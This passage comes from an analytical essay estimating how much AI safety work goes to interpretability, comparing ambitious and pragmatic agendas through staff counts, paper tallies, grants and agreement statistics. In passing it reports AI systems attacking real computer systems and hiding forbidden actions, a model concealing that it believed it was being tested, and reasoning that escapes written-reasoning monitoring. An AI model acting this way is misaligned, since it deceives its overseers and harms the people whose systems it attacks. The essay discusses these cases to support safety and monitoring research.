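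The split also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues describe their new scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", which covers any use of a model's internals and any attempt to explain its behaviour, even by reading its written reasoning. Arb's review lists monitoring of written reasoning under black-box work, with 10 to 100 FTEs. Adding it would raise the estimate for pragmatic work from 130–350 to 140–450 FTEs. The tally excludes it because it doesn't examine a model's internals, but a survey of DeepMind's own team would have to include it.

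Counting outputs instead of FTEs makes ambitious work look larger, with 80 outputs to pragmatic work's 49. Sparse coding accounts for 44 of the 80, so without it pragmatic work would be ahead. Arb also lists some outputs more than once. A post on 18 uses for deception probes appears under three pragmatic agendas, and at least five of the 49 pragmatic outputs are repeats. The lists for the ambitious agendas hardly overlap.

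### Who is named under pragmatic interpretability

Arb lists Lee Sharkey first under pragmatic interpretability, though he is better known for trying to break networks into their basic parts. He also appears under reverse engineering, where Arb lists at least two papers he co-wrote on methods for doing this. Anyone sorting researchers by agenda could count him as ambitious, pragmatic or both.

Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob are also surprising names in the entry, since their listed work applies ideas from physics to interpretability. The web version of the entry, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), gives full author lists for its three outputs. Only three of the ten people named in the entry (Nanda, Been Kim and Sam Marks) are among the outputs' 47 authors.

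Arb probably made the pragmatic entry by splitting "other interpretability" in two. Both entries have the same ten names in the same order and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, and the description of "other interpretability" still includes the word "pragmatic". Most of the ten have work listed under "other interpretability". The DeepMind essay, the first output in the pragmatic entry, came out on 1 December 2025, a day after the review's coverage ended. Arb published the review about two weeks later, so it had little time to make a new estimate.

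If Arb copied the range from one entry to the other, the tally includes the same people twice. Without them, the pragmatic group would have 100 to 290 FTEs, with a midpoint of 195, compared with 245 for ambitious work. The range of 30 to 60 would then be a poor estimate even of the number of people who describe their own work as pragmatic.

The groups often overlap. Four of the 11 people named under reverse engineering are also named under other white-box agendas. Stefan Heimersheim, for example, appears under lie detectors, and Leo Gao under sparse coding. An analyst can account for this in an FTE estimate by dividing each person's year between agendas, but only if the analyst knows how the person spent it.

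### Two teams that changed direction

Large teams sometimes announce what they are working on, which helps check estimates made by outsiders. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have announced a move towards pragmatic work.

Google DeepMind's team announced its shift to pragmatic interpretability in an eight-author essay in December 2025, having made the change over the previous year. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda denied that the team now did only applied interpretability. Its members still follow their curiosity, but they start with a setting that seems useful and aim to check after two weeks whether they have found anything they can test. For instance, they read through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, looking for strange behaviour. Counting everyone on the team as pragmatic would therefore include some fairly open-ended research.

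Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also pursuing basic science on how models think and generalise.

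Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team has also spent a lot of time investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, which interpretability researchers are well placed to study.

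Neither announcement says how many people changed what they do. The DeepMind essay does report that Lindsey's model psychiatry team at Anthropic had five people in late 2025. In the Niskanen Center's *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey says this team is part of the larger interpretability team. Arb lists the two teams separately, so adding their headcounts would count his group twice.

The DeepMind team praised Lindsey's group for its pragmatic work a year before Anthropic's announcement, so at least five people at Anthropic may already have been doing such work. The larger team probably had both ambitious and pragmatic researchers before the change and may still have both.

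### What one employer does to the result

The table gives a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's announcement could matter, using the midpoint of every range. It uses McAleese's figure of 40 FTEs for the company's safety staff as a reasonable high guess for the size of the team. It assumes all 40 were in the ambitious group when Arb made its estimates, because Arb lists Anthropic's Chris Olah under reverse engineering and several of his colleagues under sparse coding.

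| Where the 40 FTEs go | Ambitious | Pragmatic | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambitious, as in the tally | 245 (37%) | 240 (36%) | 174 (26%) |
| All pragmatic | 205 (31%) | 280 (42%) | 174 (26%) |
| Half pragmatic, half basic science | 205 (31%) | 260 (39%) | 194 (29%) |

The team is only about 6% of the total, but moving it turns a tie into a lead of 75 FTEs for pragmatic work, because each FTE moved from the ambitious group to the pragmatic group changes the gap by two. If the team has only 20 FTEs, the result is 225 ambitious and 260 pragmatic. The last row is probably closest to Lindsey's description, which includes basic science, though nothing in the announcement supports an even split.

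The tally already counts DeepMind's team as pragmatic. That team would have about 15 FTEs if it made up half of the 30 that McAleese gives DeepMind for all safety work. If those 15 had kept their old goal, the tally before Anthropic's change would have been 260 ambitious FTEs and 225 pragmatic. Decisions at two companies, affecting about 55 people, would therefore be enough to turn a 35-FTE lead for ambitious work into a 75-FTE lead for pragmatic work.

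A single employer matters even more in McAleese's narrower count, where Anthropic has 40 of the 122 FTEs, or about a third. The company's choice of priorities could therefore largely determine which approach seems to dominate that list.

These calculations assume that announced priorities match how people spend their time, but the team's recent output is hard to classify. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a better way to read out which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original tool, the J-lens, measures how small changes at one point in the network affect later results and averages these measurements over many positions in a text. Some positions give very noisy measurements, which spoil the average.

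The new version, the J++ lens, groups similar patterns of activity, makes a separate measurement for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In tests, it was better at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. That could help researchers monitor a model for hidden misbehaviour or explain how it reasons. Kola Ayonrinde led the project through Anthropic's fellowship programme, so a count of permanent staff might leave out the person who did much of the work.

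Both teams also announced changes that had happened over the previous year, so an analyst who relies on announcements could be up to a year late. Arb's estimates cover the period up to November 2025, before most of Anthropic's change. Pragmatic work may no longer be neglected among the large company teams, although it is still not a majority of the whole field in the tally.

### Whether two categories are enough

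One objection to all these calculations is that they misdescribe the field by dividing it in two, since ambitious and pragmatic researchers use the same methods and are often the same people. The DeepMind team partly agrees, writing that researchers can combine a pragmatic approach with ambitious reverse-engineering as long as they can show that their findings are true and important.

One project the team supervised shows the difficulty. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using SAEs to study why language models hallucinate. They came across features that seemed to indicate whether the model had information about the person or thing in question. By changing these features, they could make a model give a made-up answer instead of declining to answer, or respond "I don't know" to a simple question.

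The DeepMind team uses this paper as an example of its pragmatic approach. Arb lists the paper under sparse coding, which the tally counts as ambitious, but lists the two researchers who wrote it under extracting latent knowledge, which the tally counts as pragmatic.

Anthropic's method for turning internal activity into readable text is just as hard to classify as ambitious or pragmatic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

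The method is meant to make any internal activity readable, the same hope that first drew the DeepMind team to SAEs. But Anthropic also used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and agents with access to the method did better than those without it. The researchers would therefore have trouble separating the time they spent on ambitious goals from the time they spent on pragmatic ones.

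A project can also change category partway through. Lindsey supervised one that began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is (the character a chatbot plays). The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They then turned to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. A survey would have counted the project as curiosity-driven science in the first month and as pragmatic work near the end.

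The DeepMind team classifies its pragmatic projects in two independent ways, by whether they start with a task or with curiosity, and by whether they aim to improve a method or to understand something. This gives four kinds of project. Debugging a safety problem in a particular model, for example, starts with a task and aims at understanding.

Forcing everything into two groups would also make the tally much less reliable, because about a quarter of the FTEs are in the unclear group. Ambitious work would be 37% of the field if an analyst counted all of those FTEs as pragmatic, and 64% if the analyst counted them all as ambitious. Which group had the majority would therefore depend on how the analyst classified the unclear work.

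Still, the difference in goals affects what researchers do next. The DeepMind team gave SAEs a lower priority after simpler tools did better on its tasks. Researchers who wanted a complete account of a model could accept the same results and look for a better way to break the model into parts.

Surveyors could therefore get more useful results by asking researchers directly, for each project, whether the team would continue if a simpler method solved the safety problem. They could accept "partly" or "there is no safety problem" as answers, so nobody would have to put the project about the Assistant, or the four people who compare human and machine learning, into a category that doesn't fit.

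## How far the estimates can be trusted

Estimates of interpretability's share of AI safety range from 0.1% to 52%, although those based on counts of staff and papers mostly fall between 20% and 30%. The estimates use different denominators, so the table also shows the denominator for each.

| Source | Unit | Interpretability's share | Period | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | FTE, one label per organisation | 20% | 2025 | 604 FTEs in technical safety |
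| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | FTE, one range per agenda | At most 24% or 36% | Year to November 2025 | Agendas with and without "iterative alignment", all ranges at their low end |
| Tracker of conference papers | Paper, one topic each | 28% | 2019–2026 | 2,328 safety papers |
| Delaney and colleagues | Paper, one topic each | 24% | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 safety papers from three companies |
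| MATS | Presentation that "featured" interpretability | 52% | Winter 2023–24 | One cohort's presentations |
| SPAR's project list | Project, several tags allowed | 14–18% | Spring 2026 | 137 projects, including policy and biosecurity |
| Public grant records | Dollar | 0.1–4% | Since 2003 | $2.8 billion for AI safety of all kinds |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | None | December 2024 to March 2025 | 105 research areas, rated separately |

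Arb Research doesn't publish interpretability's overall share, but its ranges allow a rough upper limit. With every range at its low end, the 14 interpretability agendas have 384 FTEs and 34 of the other agendas have 692, which would make interpretability 36% of the total. Counting the remaining agendas can only lower that share. The largest is iterative alignment, which is mostly done by company teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. Arb puts it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", and including 500 lowers the limit to 24%.

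The grant figure is the least reliable. Its low end counts only the $2.55 million in identifiable interpretability grants, and its high end adds the whole $108 million base of Resolution's grant. Some money is also too recent to count. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Schmidt Sciences had not named any winners of its interpretability awards by 1 November 2026.

### Why the shares differ

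Some of the differences come purely from definitions. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may or may not count as safety research, depending on the definition. In Arb's figures, this choice can change interpretability's share by a third, even if the number of interpretability researchers stays the same.

The gap between 20% of staff and 28% of papers is harder to explain. Evaluations might account for part of it, since people who test models often publish reports instead of conference papers. Evaluations make up 100 of the 604 FTEs in McAleese's table, but only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Without evaluations, interpretability's share would be 24% of staff and 29% of papers, a gap of five points instead of eight. But the two sources categorize the field differently. Some evaluators also do red-teaming, which is a separate topic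 with 286 papers. Removing those papers too would raise interpretability's share of papers to 33% and widen the gap to nine points.

The figures of 52% at MATS and 14–18% at SPAR don't form a trend, because they come from different programmes and "featured" is a looser criterion than a tag. Part of the gap may still reflect a real decline, since MATS planned to reduce interpretability's dominance.

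A field with fewer researchers can receive more money. Interpretability has 11 times as many FTEs as AI control in McAleese's table. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, the main control organisation in that table. This is about three times the $24.2 million that interpretability gets if a fifth of Resolution's base grant counts as interpretability funding. Redwood may spend some of the money on other research, but a funder who looked only at headcounts would conclude that control was badly short of money.

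### Whether the sources are independent

Several estimates between 20% and 30% are strong evidence only if the analysts made unrelated mistakes. Suppose two estimates are each typically off by 8 percentage points. The typical error of their average is 8 × √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average is typically off by about 5.7 points. If both analysts missed mostly the same people and ρ is 0.8, it is off by about 7.6 points, so the second estimate barely improves accuracy.

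There are good reasons to expect shared errors:

- McAleese thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS for data on AI safety organisations. MATS is therefore a source for the headcount, one of the organisations in it (with 20 FTEs), and the source of the 52% figure.
- Arb's team collected posts from the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish, along with the papers of about 120 AI safety researchers and preprints that mention "AI safety" or "AI alignment". Academics who don't use those phrases or post on the forum could easily be missing from both Arb's review and McAleese's list.
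- Delaney and colleagues consulted earlier lists of research areas when they chose their categories, and one of their main sources was a 2022 list from Open Philanthropy.

The field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also supports people who measure the field. It funded Arb's review. The tracker of conference papers had a small grant from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, so it has other backers too.

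Coefficient, its grantees and the analysts may all know the same groups, which would make a laboratory outside that network less likely to get a grant and also less likely to appear on a list. This is a more likely problem than Coefficient influencing the numbers, and none of the evidence above shows that it did.

The 28% figure for conference papers is the most independent estimate because it doesn't start from a list of safety organisations. It depends heavily on one language model's judgement, but McAleese's estimate has a different weakness, so the rough agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement between McAleese and Arb would be.

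### Estimating how many people both lists miss

Two lists can also help estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see how many of those have marks. The estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of names on both, and N is the whole population. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the first list should contain the same fraction of the second list as it does of the whole field. In symbols, m/n2 = n1/N, which rearranges to the formula.

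All the numbers in this example are invented. List A has 120 interpretability researchers from the staff pages of safety organisations. List B has 100 people who have written interpretability papers, 40 of whom are also on list A. The estimate is 120 × 100 / 40 = 300 researchers. Together the lists contain 180 different people, so they miss about 120.

The method fails if both lists favour well-known groups, for example if the field has 300 researchers and the 100 who work in those groups are much more likely to be on either list.

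| Invented group | Researchers | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Little known | 200 | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 100 | 62 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 62 names, so the estimate falls to 120 × 100 / 62, or about 194. An analyst would conclude that the lists missed only about 36 people when they actually missed 142. The overlap is large because the same famous people appear on both lists, so it is poor evidence that the lists are nearly complete.

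Estimating each group separately fixes the problem in this example, giving 80 × 70 / 56 = 100 well-known researchers and 40 × 30 / 6 = 200 little-known ones. But the second figure relies on only six shared names. One more shared name would lower it to 171, and one fewer would raise it to 240. The analyst also has to know which researchers are little known, perhaps using type of employer as a guide.

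If the two lists tend to cover different people, the estimate will be too high instead. For example, if list A covers only safety organisations and list B mostly covers universities, they might share just ten names, and the formula would give 1,200 researchers. Missing half of the true matches, for instance because people spell their names differently, doubles the estimate. The formula also can't account for people who had no chance of being on either list, such as company researchers who neither publish nor appear on a staff page.

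A commenter on McAleese's headcount listed some organisations, and McAleese replied that he had never come across them in his search. This shows that McAleese's list was incomplete, but not by how much. The commenter was presumably naming organisations because they were missing, so the two lists were bound to have almost no overlap.

A better test would compare staff pages with the author lists from the tracker's conference papers. Both sources would have to cover the same year and use the same definition of interpretability.

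### Whether two people would sort the work in the same way

Finding every researcher wouldn't help much if analysts couldn't agree on who was doing ambitious work and who was doing pragmatic work. To test this, two coders (people who assign the labels) can sort the same projects separately, using the same written definitions. Simple agreement is a misleading measure because the coders would agree on some projects even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

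κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of projects on which the coders agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 100 invented projects.

| | B chooses ambitious | B chooses pragmatic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
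| A chooses ambitious | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A chooses pragmatic | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The coders agree on 70 projects, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would choose "ambitious" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of projects and "pragmatic" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, which means they achieved about 38% of the possible improvement over chance.

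Two coders could both report that 60% of the field is ambitious while disagreeing about how to label 30 of 100 projects. The 60% estimate might still be right, but a funder who used the labels to choose projects would fund quite different ones depending on the coder.

Correcting for chance matters even more when one label is rare. About 4% of the papers in the conference tracker are on safety, so a model that labeled every paper as non-safety would match the tracker's labels about 96% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

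Neither McAleese nor Arb reports a test of agreement between coders. Delaney and colleagues assigned categories by hand, checked them with a language model and changed some as a result, but their description of the method gives no rate of agreement. The tracker's makers published their instructions and the model's reasoning, so others could test agreement on their data. None of these four sources tests the labels "ambitious" and "pragmatic".

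The coders would also need to agree on which projects to sort. Barez and colleagues say that tracing a model's behaviour to its training data is not generally a mechanistic method under their criteria, but Arb lists that work under interpretability. A high kappa for projects that everyone already accepts as interpretability would not measure disagreements like this one.

Such a test would take fairly little work. If two people each spent ten minutes per project on 200 projects, they would need about 67 hours in total.

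### Whether shares are sounder than totals

An estimate of a research area's share can be right even when the total is far too low, as long as the count misses the same proportion of researchers in every area. Suppose a field has 1,500 researchers, 300 of them (20%) in interpretability. An analyst who finds only half the researchers in each area counts 150 out of 750, which is still 20%.

But an analyst who finds 80% of the interpretability researchers and 40% of the others counts 240 out of 720, or 33%. With those two rates swapped, the count is 120 out of 1,080, or 11%. What matters is how much better the analyst is at finding one group than the other:

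observed odds = true odds × (fraction of interpretability found / fraction of everything else found)

The true ratio of interpretability researchers to others here is 300 to 1,200, or 1 to 4, which is a share of 20%. A count that is twice as likely to find an interpretability researcher as anyone else would put the ratio at 2 to 4, which is a share of 33%.

The same rule gives a rough margin of error for the real figures. If McAleese could have been up to twice as good at finding one group as the other, the true share behind the 20% could be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Under the same assumption, the range for the tracker's 28% is 16% to 44%. These ranges overlap so much that uneven success in finding the two groups could alone explain the difference between 20% and 28%.

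Delaney and colleagues published a count and then corrected it, so the first version can be checked against the second. The first version had 61 papers, 17 of them (28%) on mechanistic interpretability. The corrected version has 80 papers, 19 of them (24%) on interpretability. The first total was therefore 24% too low, while the share was only four percentage points too high. The share was too high because the first version had 89% as many interpretability papers as the corrected one, but only 72% as many papers on everything else.

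Academics are probably the largest group that the headcount misses more in some research areas than in others. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academic work on AI safety had grown faster than the number of people in new organisations. Delaney and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability may suit universities particularly well, because it doesn't require the largest models and leads to publishable papers. If so, a list of safety organisations misses a larger share of interpretability than of other safety work, and the 20% estimate is too low. But universities also do a lot of research on adversarial robustness, so the headcount could be missing even more of that.

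Unpublished company work probably biases paper counts in the other direction, because interpretability has been relatively safe to publish. But Delaney and colleagues note that companies have a commercial reason to hold back safety research that also makes their systems more capable. If interpretability starts to improve products, companies may do more of it but publish less, and its share of papers would fall.

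Estimates of grant funding are even less reliable, because a single missing grant can be so large. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient's public database omits the grants to Resolution and Redwood. When the missing money is in a few very large grants, there is no reason to expect the undercount to be even, so a share of grant money is no more reliable than a total.

### Which decisions the numbers can support

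The present numbers are good enough for a decision that would change only if they were very wrong, not if interpretability's share were 28% instead of 20%. A donor looking for areas of technical safety where almost nobody works can rule out interpretability, since even a share of 11% would be about 66 of McAleese's 604 FTEs. Someone organising a conference for the whole field can plan for hundreds of people rather than tens of thousands.

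The estimates are not good enough to show whether the balance is changing. If interpretability's share of the headcount appeared to rise from 20% to 25% next year, the analyst might simply have become a third better at finding interpretability researchers relative to everyone else. Adding one large university group could account for much of the increase. To measure a change, an analyst would have to apply the same rules to the same kinds of sources in both years, and revise the earlier count whenever they found a group that had already existed then.

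A funder deciding whether to move money between ambitious and pragmatic work also needs better numbers, unless it would make the same choice for any plausible split. The most useful improvements would be a list of projects that two coders have sorted separately and staff numbers from the large companies. The companies could easily supply those numbers without revealing any research.

Coefficient knows about its own unpublished grants, so it can see most of the philanthropic money. But a small donor who relies on the public database could mistake a well-funded group for a neglected one. For any single grant, the donor can avoid this by asking applicants who else funds them.
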